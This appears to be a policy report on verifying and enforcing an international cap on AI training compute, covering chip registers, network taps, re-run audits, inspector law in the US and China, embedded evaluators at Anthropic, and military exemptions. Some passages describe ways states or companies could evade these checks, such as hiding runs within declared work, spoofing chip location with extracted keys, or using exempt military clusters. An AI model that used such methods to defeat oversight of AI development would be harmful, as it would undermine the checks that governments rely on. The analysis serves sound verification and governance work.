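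According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to establish both that a country has declared all its relevant chips and that the declared chips did only what their owners reported. A country could pass only one of these tests and still be cheating. The table lists the main methods, roughly from those that find chips to those that reveal what the chips did.

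| Method | What it can show | Readiness | What it may expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain records | how many chips a country should have | good for new chips from the big makers | sales and customers |
| Satellite images and power data | where large sites are and how busy | in use today | little that rivals can't already see |
| On-site inspectors | how many chips a site has and how they connect | ready, if someone lets them in | the design of the cluster |
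| Network measurements | whether traffic between chips fits the declared work | speed limits fairly near; monitoring devices need development | possibly the model itself |
| Chip-based records | where a chip is and what it ran | present chips not secure enough | a history of the owner's work |
| Re-running declared work | whether the owner's records are true | needs research and a trusted computer | code, data and copies of the model |
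| Whistleblowers | hidden sites and false records | ready | whatever the informant knows |

### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking AI chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Few firms make the chips, whereas developers are getting better at training one model across many sites, so a cheat could spread a training run over several ordinary-looking buildings. TSMC knows how many chips it made, and Nvidia knows who first bought them. A register like the one in the MIRI draft would track each chip after that first sale.

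Chips become harder to trace after the first sale. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024. Its middle estimate, 140,000, would nearly fill three data centres of 50,000 chips each. Chips that SMIC makes for Huawei never pass through a foreign supplier, so outsiders would depend on Chinese records of them until inspectors could watch the factory.

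Satellites can easily find the largest sites. A centre with 50,000 H100s draws about 70 megawatts and needs large substations and cooling plant. But sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft lets an owner leave undeclared, need about 22 kilowatts, less than many restaurant kitchens. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. Electricity records also show how heavily a site is used, though a busy site may be running models for customers rather than training them.

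Inspectors could begin work immediately if owners admitted them. They would count chips, compare serial numbers with the register and install cameras to detect any removal of hardware. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access at first, and hope that tamper-resistant features in the chips will later reduce the number of visits needed. Inspectors might see how a company has wired its machines together, which competitors would pay to know, although the code and the model are worth far more.

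### Finding out what the chips did

To train a large model, developers divide the work among thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging corrections to the model's parameters. For a model with 400 billion parameters, a full set of corrections is about 800 gigabytes. A large group of chips using a model to answer questions sends out only text, perhaps a few megabytes a second.

This difference gives inspectors a way to prevent training without reading any code. Engineers would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. A single set of corrections would take 22 hours to pass through a link of 10 megabytes a second, and a training run needs many thousands of exchanges. The link would still be fast enough for text. *Mechanisms to Verify* says this setup would probably need only minor changes to existing technology.

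But 128 H100s can train a fairly large model by themselves. On the MIRI draft's assumptions, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three months but would need 25 years to reach 10²⁶. Slow links would therefore be a much stronger barrier under a high cap than under a low one. Developers have also found ways to train with much less communication, so inspectors would have to keep testing whether the speed limit still worked.

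A network tap reveals more because it copies the traffic between chips and checks it against the owner's account of the work. Since that traffic can contain the model, both sides would have to examine the tap's design, and a secure machine would have to analyse the data without letting it leave. Engineers still need to design suitable taps or find existing ones.

Chips could also keep records of their own, the simplest being their location. A server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. The proof depends on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracts the key can make the chip seem to be somewhere else.

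More elaborate features would log traces of each job for confidential analysis. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually give the most precise evidence of any method, but owners might have to replace chips that are not secure enough. Both sides would also have to trust whoever designed the feature. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. Each government would be similarly suspicious of a logging feature designed by a company from the other country, such as Nvidia or Huawei. One compromise is to attach a separate, tamper-proof processor that both sides have examined. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips.

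Re-running declared work is the check most like a financial audit. A company saves a copy of its model at intervals during training, with the code and data it used. An inspector picks one saved copy, repeats the training up to the next, and checks that the results match. Power meters and other sensors supply the total that the declared jobs must add up to.

The lower the cap, the more exact the accounts must be. A centre with 50,000 H100s has 36 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, or 2 percent of that total, which a company could hide by slightly overstating its other work. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be far too big to hide this way.

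Suppose the month's log has 10,000 equal entries and 2 percent of them are false. Inspectors who re-ran 100 entries at random would have an 87 percent chance of picking at least one false entry (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), and would use 1 percent of the site's computation. The 87 percent figure assumes that a false entry always fails the test, and researchers have not yet worked out how to catch code or data written to pass it. The re-run also needs a computer that the company, its government and the inspectors all trust with the company's most valuable secrets, which *Mechanisms to Verify* calls "a tall order".

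### How much the layers add up to

Baker and colleagues group these methods into six layers: security features in chips, network taps, sensors backed by re-runs, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Any one layer, if complete, could verify compliance by itself. The layers have different weaknesses, so a government that bribed an engineer or broke a chip's security would still have to defeat the others.

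They conclude that states could eventually be confident in such a system, but that cheats will probably be able to get around the chips and devices until researchers make substantial progress. The people-based layers are available sooner. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. A similar programme for AI could offer asylum to informants and their families. Its success would depend on how many people knew about the violation and how loyal they were.

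*Mechanisms to Verify* also finds that most methods are years from use, but it gives a more hopeful assessment of doing without them, because inspectors with enough access can often make up for missing technology. That access would reduce companies' secrecy. A company that can't yet prove its compliance through a sealed device has to let inspectors look, and under the MIRI draft one of them would represent a rival government.

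Most of this research also concerns runs larger than the MIRI cap allows. Baker and colleagues consider thousands of chips working for several months. Five thousand H100s running for two months perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the MIRI cap. Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ lies well within the range they studied. The lower cap is safer if everyone obeys it, but other countries would find it much harder to tell whether the United States and China were obeying it.

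### Why a FLOP cap wears away

Even perfect accounts would protect a fixed cap only for a while. Sixteen H100s would need 198 years to train a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP at today's efficiency. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, after six years the same result would take 1/729 of the computation, and the sixteen chips could finish in 99 days. The run would still need permission under the MIRI draft because it would exceed 10²² FLOP, but nobody would have had to declare the cluster, and no inspector would be there. This estimate favors the cheater, because some efficient methods work only at large scale.

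Progress may already be faster than this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, examined research at Anthropic in October 2026. It found that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025, according to a letter from Anthropic's Pip White (2026) to a British parliamentary committee. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research, though with substantial uncertainty. That rate isn't a direct measure of algorithmic efficiency, but if efficiency gains also doubled their pace, from threefold to ninefold a year, the six years in the example would shrink to three.

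Negotiators could keep lowering the thresholds, which would bring ever smaller computers under inspection in every member country. Or they could restrict the research itself, as the MIRI draft does. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms for checking compliance with such restrictions, though some are preventive measures more than verification.

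Checking is difficult because new ideas need little hardware. Scher cites an analysis of two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of the innovations behind them took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a secret laboratory would eventually want a bigger cluster. Under an agreement, inspectors would be watching nearly all of those.

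One of the paper's best ideas is to have inspectors, or their software, review the code of every substantial training run for methods that nobody had used before the agreement. A covert group might still invent a better algorithm, but it couldn't use it on a monitored cluster without revealing it to the inspectors. The check wouldn't detect a group with a large secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

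For now, people are easier to watch than ideas. Scher thinks the researchers who matter number in the thousands or tens of thousands. He guesses that criminal penalties would cut the effort going into frontier research to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If AI systems take over most of the research, anyone cheating will need only chips and a copy of a capable model, and fewer people will be in a position to inform on the project.

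Research restrictions would fall most heavily on American and Chinese companies, which employ most of the relevant people, and this would help answer the charge of discrimination. But the restrictions would also apply to universities everywhere. A professor in Nairobi might have to register an experiment in advance and submit the results before publishing them. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, which is a much smaller worry with a limit on the size of training runs.

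### Inspectors and American law

An American president who signed a compute cap could not simply send inspectors into a data centre in Texas, because the Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner turns them away. A judge can issue that warrant without evidence of a violation if the business was chosen under a neutral inspection plan, and random visits to registered data centres would fit that rule well.

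In a few closely regulated industries, inspectors can enter without a warrant. The Supreme Court counted four such industries in 2015 (liquor, guns, mines and car junkyards) and declined to add hotels. Congress could try to make large-scale AI training a fifth, but the companies would almost certainly sue.

Stationing inspectors permanently at a private cluster may count as taking property, which the government would have to pay for. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court ruled that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land for part of the day. But the ruling left room for inspections that a government reasonably attaches to a licence, so Congress could license large clusters and make access a condition. Nuclear power offers a good precedent. Scher notes that the American regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every plant since 1978.

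Trade secrets can count as property too. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it discloses business data after promising to keep them confidential. If a foreign inspector leaked the design of a leading model, its developer could claim billions of dollars.

Congress has already set rules for foreign inspectors in private plants, in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. American officials first ask for the owner's consent. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the officials need an administrative warrant of the kind the Supreme Court described in 1978. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, they need a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. The president may also refuse an inspection that could threaten national security, even though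 the convention gives members no right to refuse a challenge inspection. The Senate added the condition that inspectors may not send samples to laboratories outside the United States.

A compute agreement with the same limits would be weakest in the cases that raised the most suspicion. China might have satellite images and an intercepted message suggesting a forbidden run, but refuse to show either to an American judge. The equivalent of the condition about samples would be that inspectors could not take saved copies of a model abroad to re-run the training. The trusted computer for the re-run would have to be in the United States, and China would presumably insist on having one in China.

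The timetable for chemical weapons inspections is also far too slow. It lets a country wait up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive before admitting them to a challenged site. A centre with 50,000 H100s could complete seven training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP each in that time. Even if the accusation was true, the inspectors might find nothing unless the site already had records that the owner couldn't alter.

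American delay has caused unequal treatment before. International inspectors did not start inspecting commercial chemical plants in the United States until 2000, three years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, and by then plants in Europe and Japan had been admitting them for some time. A similar delay under a compute cap would look like a transition period for American companies, whatever its cause.

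Restrictions on research would also raise First Amendment problems. American courts rarely let the government block publication in advance. In 1979 the government won a temporary order stopping a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

### Inspectors and Chinese law

In China, by contrast, no independent court could stop the party leadership if it decided to open ByteDance's data centres to inspectors. Company law requires firms to support Communist Party branches in their offices, and state investors hold small stakes with special influence in parts of ByteDance and Alibaba. China has also admitted international inspectors to its chemical industry since the 1990s, so foreign inspection of Chinese companies would not be new.

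The same authority could order a company to conceal a cluster. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn about it. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. In 2024 China broadened its state secrets law to cover "work secrets", official information that isn't classified but could cause harm if it got out.

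An engineer in Hangzhou who told inspectors about an undeclared data centre might therefore go to prison. China would have to pass a law making such reports legal, and its engineers would have to believe the law would protect them.

### Whether outsiders could trust both equally

Suppose 300 people know about a forbidden project, and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year is 95 percent. If fear of prison cuts each person's chance to 0.1 percent, the chance of a report falls to 26 percent. These figures are illustrative, but they show how the same whistleblower clause could produce very different evidence in the two countries.

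Outsiders checking the United States have other advantages. Reporters investigate its companies, shareholders sue them and Congress can summon their executives, which is how some failures of its own chip controls became public. But the United States also has secret programmes, whose engineers face prison for talking too. Either country could put a cluster inside a classified site, and openness elsewhere would not reveal it.

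China could reasonably complain that a single order would open its data centres to inspectors, while an American company could challenge an inspection in court. If China refused an inspection by citing state secrets, or the United States by citing a judge's order, officials on the other side would see the refusal as a cover for cheating.

To avoid judging the excuses, the agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, as Baker and colleagues point out. If inspectors could not enter within a set number of hours, the country would be in breach, whether a judge in Texas or a ministry in Beijing had blocked them. The United States and China would then have to change their own laws before the cap took effect. Inspectors would also need to rely more on cameras, meters and a permanent presence in China, where informants are less likely to come forward. China would probably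 not accept the agreement unless it required the same equipment in America.

Brazil would still be worse placed than either of them. It has no spy satellites or large intelligence service to fill the gaps. It might also reasonably have more confidence in a clean report on the United States than in one on China. Equal inspection duties would narrow that difference but not remove it.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

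One American company has begun admitting outside evaluators, though no law requires it. Under Amodei's plan to control the pace of frontier AI development, evaluators embedded in a company verify that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and considers them the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

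According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to employees. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. There are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic is itself paying Accenture, though the company says pooled or government money would be better.

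In October six METR employees joined them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). These terms are a real improvement on those METR had when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They had only the company's own internal report to go on, and Anthropic had the right to block publication, though it let the review appear without redactions.

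The new terms still let Anthropic withhold important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but must rely on METR's account of what it showed.

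The parliamentary committee asked for the full report. White refused on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial secrecy was no reason to withhold a confidential copy, and asked for one by 11 December. If a committee of the British parliament can't see the evidence, a Chinese inspector is unlikely to see it.

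The withheld information is also close to what a compute cap would require. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training details as examples of information too commercially sensitive to publish. An evaluator inside the company might know how many FLOP went into a model but be unable to tell anyone outside whether the total exceeded 10²⁶.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too many social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The last point is the strongest, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisors for writing a report it dislikes. Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's findings so far, so they haven't tested its tolerance much. A report that it had broken a promise would be a better test. Apollo Research, which also tests AI models, is more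 enthusiastic about embedded evaluation in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), but warns that it may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

An international inspector's authority would instead come from an agreement between governments. The United States would owe the other parties access to its developers, even if a company objected. The inspector would visit every developer above the threshold, including any that had never volunteered, and would report to governments that the company hadn't chosen. Anthropic's evaluators check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments, which don't include a cap on training.

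Voluntary access could still help researchers develop the methods that a treaty would need. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and suggest that voluntary company commitments could start them. METR could, for example, install power meters on one Anthropic cluster, re-run a sample of the declared work, and publish only whether the total matched the declaration. If that worked without leaking secrets, other companies would have less reason to say such checks were impossible.

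In November Amodei proposed that American law provide for embedded evaluators, which could stop a company from ending the evaluators' access at will. The law would be much more useful to Brazil if it also required the evaluators to certify how much computation was used to train each model, and to do so to a body in which Brazil had a seat. China would have to require the same at ByteDance and DeepSeek.

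## Exemptions for military and government computing

Congress could require companies to admit inspectors as a condition of their licences, but neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to welcome a rival's inspectors at a weapons laboratory or an intelligence agency. Negotiators would face pressure to leave military and government computing out of a compute cap, as they have left it out of several existing agreements. A broad exemption would let the two governments with the most chips keep training models they had forbidden everyone else to train.

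### Why governments would want one

Some government computers do secret work that has little to do with AI. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, simulates nuclear weapons so that the United States can maintain its warheads without testing them. It has about 44,000 AMD processors, each with roughly the same peak 16-bit speed as an H100. The MIRI draft would require the United States to declare any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, a threshold El Capitan far exceeds. An inspector who watched it closely might learn a good deal about American warheads.

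China has similar machines but discloses less about them. It has kept its fastest supercomputers out of the public world ranking. In 2021 the United States restricted exports to seven Chinese supercomputing organisations that it linked to the Chinese military or weapons programmes.

Both militaries also use models that companies have trained. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In December it opened GenAI.mil, a site that initially offered Google's Gemini to about three million military and civilian staff. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the Chinese state arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's models, and that Chinese army procurement notices mentioned DeepSeek. A year earlier, Reuters had found that Chinese military researchers were adapting Llama, an open model from the American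 company Meta. Neither military publishes how much computing capacity it has for AI.

Under the MIRI draft, armies could keep running any model trained before the agreement without an exemption, but they would need one to train larger replacements. A military may want its own model because it dislikes a supplier's terms. In early 2026, for example, the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

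Distrust would add to the pressure. If Chinese officials suspected a secret American project, they would want a military programme that could catch up quickly, and American officials would respond the same way if they suspected China. The two countries would then continue, through their military programmes, the race that the agreement was intended to stop.

### What 10,000 exempt chips could do

On the MIRI draft's assumptions about speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. An exempt cluster of this size could therefore reach the cap of 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours. With 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of peak, it would take just under three days.

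In a year, the cluster could complete about 310 training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP each, or use 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train one model. It could perform as much computation as was used to train a model of GPT-4's generation in about 12 days, and as much as was used for Grok 4 in about 19 months. El Capitan could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six to seven hours if its operators could train a model on it as efficiently as the draft assumes for H100s.

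A cluster of 10,000 H100s would be cheap for a large military. At the draft's 2025 prices, the chips would cost a little over $300 million, roughly the price of four F-35 fighters. They would draw about 14 megawatts, which some large bases already use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre of this size, but finding it wouldn't reveal what it was being used for if the agreement kept inspectors out.

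The benefits of the exemption would also be hard to confine to military and government projects. The finished model is a set of files, which an officer could hand to a contractor or another ministry. Staff could take better training methods back to civilian companies, which would then get more out of each permitted FLOP. And if the danger comes from losing control of a very capable model, it is much the same whether the army or a company trained it.

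### How other agreements treat military work

The United States' voluntary offer to the IAEA allows inspection of its nuclear facilities, "excluding only those facilities associated with activities with direct national security significance". The United States decides which facilities those are. The exclusion does limited harm under the NPT, because the treaty already allows the United States to make nuclear weapons. Under a compute cap, the same wording would exclude some of the sites that other countries most want to check. The United States could also argue that a private data centre became significant to national security when its owner signed a defence contract.

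Countries without nuclear weapons have a narrower exemption. The treaty forbids them from making nuclear explosives but not from having military reactors, such as those that power submarines. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model inspection agreement therefore lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use that the treaty permits. The state must declare that it won't use the material in weapons, keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition, and accept inspection again when the material returns to peaceful use. It must also agree on an arrangement with the IAEA, but the agency's consent covers only matters such as timing and reporting, and "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity".

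Australia and Brazil, which both plan nuclear-powered submarines, have opened talks with the IAEA about how it would apply such a rule. China has objected strongly to the Australian plan, under which the United States and Britain would supply reactors containing weapons-grade uranium. Even so, the IAEA would know how much uranium had gone into a submarine and could look for the same amount when it came out. Training a model, however, uses up no chips, so if a government withdrew 10,000 H100s from inspection for a year and then returned them, inspectors would count 10,000 H100s and learn nothing about what the chips had been used to train.

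Recent AI laws exclude military work more completely. The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", and this exclusion can cover a private contractor as well as an army. If someone later uses the system for civilian work, the Act applies. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI goes further and excludes national defence altogether. It also lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that they respect international law and democratic institutions.

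These exclusions are easier to defend within the two texts, since both mainly regulate how AI affects people's safety and rights. A cap on training couldn't exclude military systems in the same way, because a general-purpose model has no fixed purpose while a developer is training it. The same model could later help plan an attack or answer a bank's customers. A government could call a training run military and decide what the model was for after finishing it.

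The Chemical Weapons Convention has no military exemption. Its ban covers armies, and inspectors may ask to enter a military base. The host can protect unrelated secrets through "managed access". It may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings instead of seeing them all. If the host gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern another way, and it may not use these protections to hide a violation.

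Foreign inspection of a military site is possible, since international inspectors watched the American army destroy its chemical weapons until it finished in 2023. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets a member request a challenge inspection of another member it suspects of a violation. These inspections are harder, and no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Inspection methods would also need to change for AI, because logging off the computers protects secrets at a chemical plant but would hide the activity that inspectors had come to check in a data centre.

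### The openings in the MIRI draft

Article IV of the MIRI draft applies the cap to governments' own training runs and contains no exception for armed forces, so an army that trained a model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would break the rule just as a company would. But the draft treats sensitive sites differently and allows some larger runs.

Article VII lets the Coalition Technical Body vary its checks according to how likely a site is to do AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. A sensitive site might have more automated monitoring and "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors". Scher and colleagues note that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, and that some of their large computers have nothing to do with AI. Inspectors would still have to establish that nobody was using those computers for forbidden training. Scher and colleagues also concede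 that varying the checks might make the agreement seem unfair.

Under this clause, the United States could let Chinese inspectors count El Capitan's processors and install sensors that both countries had examined, while keeping the inspectors away from its screens and data. If the sensors worked, the duty would remain equal despite the reduced access. If the technical body can't get sufficient assurance about a site, another part of Article VII requires the owner to switch the hardware off and let inspectors confirm that it stays off. The United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, which weakens what would otherwise be a strong protection against abuse, because either could block a finding against its own laboratory.

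Smaller military runs are also a problem, because Article IV requires that American and Chinese inspectors be able to see the training data and code before they approve a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The notes on the article forbid inspectors to disclose classified data, so Scher and colleagues evidently expect them to see some. An army is unlikely to show its classified data to a rival. Article VII relaxes the requirements for physical access at sensitive sites, but the draft doesn't say whether this overrides the stricter duties in Article IV. If it doesn't, militaries would in practice have to stay below 10²² FLOP, which 10,000 H100s reach in 17 minutes. If it does, the United States and China would be exempt from a procedure that binds every civilian laboratory.

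The second opening is the list of supervised exceptions to the cap in Article IV. The list covers medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations and "other activities deemed safe by the Director-General". The clause sets no upper limit on these training runs and neither includes nor excludes military ones. An army could ask to train a model that drives supply trucks, which might be fairly harmless. It could also ask to train a large model that finds flaws in its own networks, but the same model might also find flaws in other countries' networks.

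Because either council member can veto an exception, the United States couldn't easily obtain one that China feared. But the two could still choose not to veto each other's requests, and Brazil would have no vote. The draft could reduce this risk by excluding general-purpose military models from the exceptions and requiring the technical body to publish the size and purpose of every run it authorises. Publication might embarrass a country's military, but it would show other countries how often the two leading states were exceeding the cap.

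### What the two governments said in November 2026

The understanding Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen concerns how armies use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that use AI, Reuters reports. In the same interview he described a narrower rule, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The difference could matter for a drone that picks its own target during an operation a general has already approved.

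Xi called in Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the military agreement will work.

The understanding does extend one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's account covers military operations more generally. The September summit had also dealt with conduct. Stan (2026) cites a Chinese statement in *‘Always under human control’* that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they agreed to speed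 up work on military crisis communications. These steps could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding.

The understanding doesn't limit training, however. If the Chinese army trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI cap, and had it recommend targets to an officer who approved each strike, the army would still be keeping to the understanding. It would break the understanding if it let a drone launch a major attack by itself, even if the drone's model had been trained with only 10²¹ FLOP, far below the cap. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

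A rule could cover both use and training. Baker gives the example of requiring developers to train any large model used in an autonomous weapon in ways that reduce unintended behaviour. Inspectors would then have to examine military training, and Trump and Xi have not agreed to allow such inspections.

### Three ways to write the rule

Negotiators could exempt military computing entirely, apply the cap to it through managed access, or give each country a fixed military allowance.

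| | Full exemption | Equal cap with managed access | Equal cap with a declared quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must obey the cap | civilian developers | everyone | everyone, outside an allowance of the same size for each state |
| What inspectors learn at a military site | nothing | the number of chips, how they connect and whether they are training a model | the number of chips and how long they run |
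| What 10,000 H100s could do there without detection | reach 10²⁴ FLOP every 28 hours | little, if the sensors work | train whatever the quota allows |
| Closest precedent | the exclusion in the American safeguards agreement | chemical weapons inspections at military bases | the chemical weapons convention's one-tonne allowance |

A full exemption for every country could be formally equal, since Kenya's army would have the same freedom as America's. But Kenya has few chips, and the agreement would control how many more it could buy. If the United States and China kept the exemption for themselves, they would openly recreate the NPT's two classes of states. In either case, other countries would struggle to detect abuse. They might learn from sales records that a base had received 10,000 chips, but they could not tell whether the chips were running a weapons simulation or training a model,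 or whether a project on army land belonged to the army or to a company.

Managed access keeps the duty the same for everyone and varies only how inspectors check it. A cluster of 10,000 H100s has 1,250 servers with eight chips each. A violator would need about 390 chips, or 49 servers, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP within 30 days. Inspectors who examined 75 servers at random during the run would have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of the 49. They would have to recognise training from a server's cables and sensors, without reading the data. They would also need sensors that worked between visits, because the whole cluster could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in only 28 hours.

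Cold War inspections offer some encouragement. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet and American inspectors watched the gates of each other's former missile factories. They could weigh and sometimes x-ray departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but couldn't go inside the factory. Scher and colleagues think that watching a data centre from outside would provide clues, such as its power use and heat, but not enough assurance by itself. Baker argues that states could accept chip inspections, since they accepted worse exposure in nuclear arms control, provided that engineers first develop ways to inspect chips without revealing what is on them. Those methods are still too immature for an army to trust them with its secrets or for a rival to rely on the results.

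A quota would require less from the sensors. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets every member hold up to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and the limit is the same for the United States as for Malta. A compute agreement could similarly give each military the same number of chip-hours a year. Inspectors would count the chips and measure their power use without learning what the chips were used for.

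The quota is hard to size. On the draft's assumptions, 280,000 H100-hours are enough for 10²⁴ FLOP. A quota of half that amount would keep sixteen chips running all year, which would be of little value to a large military. A quota of 2.8 million H100-hours would let an army reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, well above the cap. The army could also save the model at the end of each year and resume training it the next, putting 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP into one model over five years. To prevent this, inspectors would have to check whether each run started from scratch, which would require some of the access that the quota was supposed to avoid.

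The United States would probably ask for a bigger quota than Malta's because it has a bigger military. Granting it would mean that countries no longer had the same duty. A small, uniform quota would be tolerable while engineers improved the sensors, but managed access answers the charge of discrimination better and is much more likely to catch a cheat.

Governments could test whether foreign inspectors can distinguish AI training from simulations, and they wouldn't have to open a secret site to do it. El Capitan has a smaller sister machine, Tuolumne, that uses the same processors for unclassified research. American officials could run both kinds of work there and let Chinese and Brazilian engineers try to identify each with their sensors.

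## Who could enforce a cap against the United States or China

If sensors showed that an American data centre had trained a model far above the cap, other governments would have to make the United States stop. The usual penalty in these proposals is losing access to chips, which would do little to a country that controls much of the supply. China would be easier to hurt this way, but it makes some of its own chips and has lived with American restrictions for years.

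Enforcement would matter less if leaders thought superintelligence would endanger its owner as much as anyone else. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) makes this argument by contrasting nuclear weapons, which give their owner an advantage over rivals, with a superintelligence that nobody can control, which would "kill you too". Governments that believed this would have little reason to cheat. But a cap also has to restrain a government that doesn't believe it, or that thinks one more generation of models would be safe.

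### A complaint from Brazil

Suppose Brazilian officials suspect that an American company is training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP at an undeclared site in Texas. Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, Brazil first reports its concern to the United States, the Executive Council and the head of the Coalition Technical Body. The United States must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If Brazil is not convinced, it can ask the council for help and request a challenge inspection.

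The United States could refuse an inspection, because it and China must both agree to one and no rule makes an accused council member stand aside. It could also delay the inspection, because the council has no deadline for deciding.

If the United States did agree, it would have to open the site within 24 hours. Until then, officials from another party could search people and vehicles leaving the site. Both the United States and Brazil would have to approve the inspectors. A site with 50,000 H100s would take about two months to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so inspectors who arrived after a week could still find the run under way.

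The council would then decide whether the United States had broken the agreement. It could demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend forceful measures. Each of these decisions would again need American consent.

| Step | If the United States is accused | If Brazil is accused |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | due within five days | due within five days |
| Challenge inspection | the United States can block it | Brazil has no vote |
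| Choice of inspectors | the United States must approve them | Brazil must approve them |
| Finding of a violation | the United States can block it | Brazil has no vote |
| Sanctions or surrender of chips | the United States can block them | Brazil has no vote |
| Forceful action by one party | any party may act alone | any party may act alone |

China, with its own inspectors, satellites and spies, would be much better placed than Brazil to notice a violation by the United States. But it would still need American consent to inspect an undeclared site.

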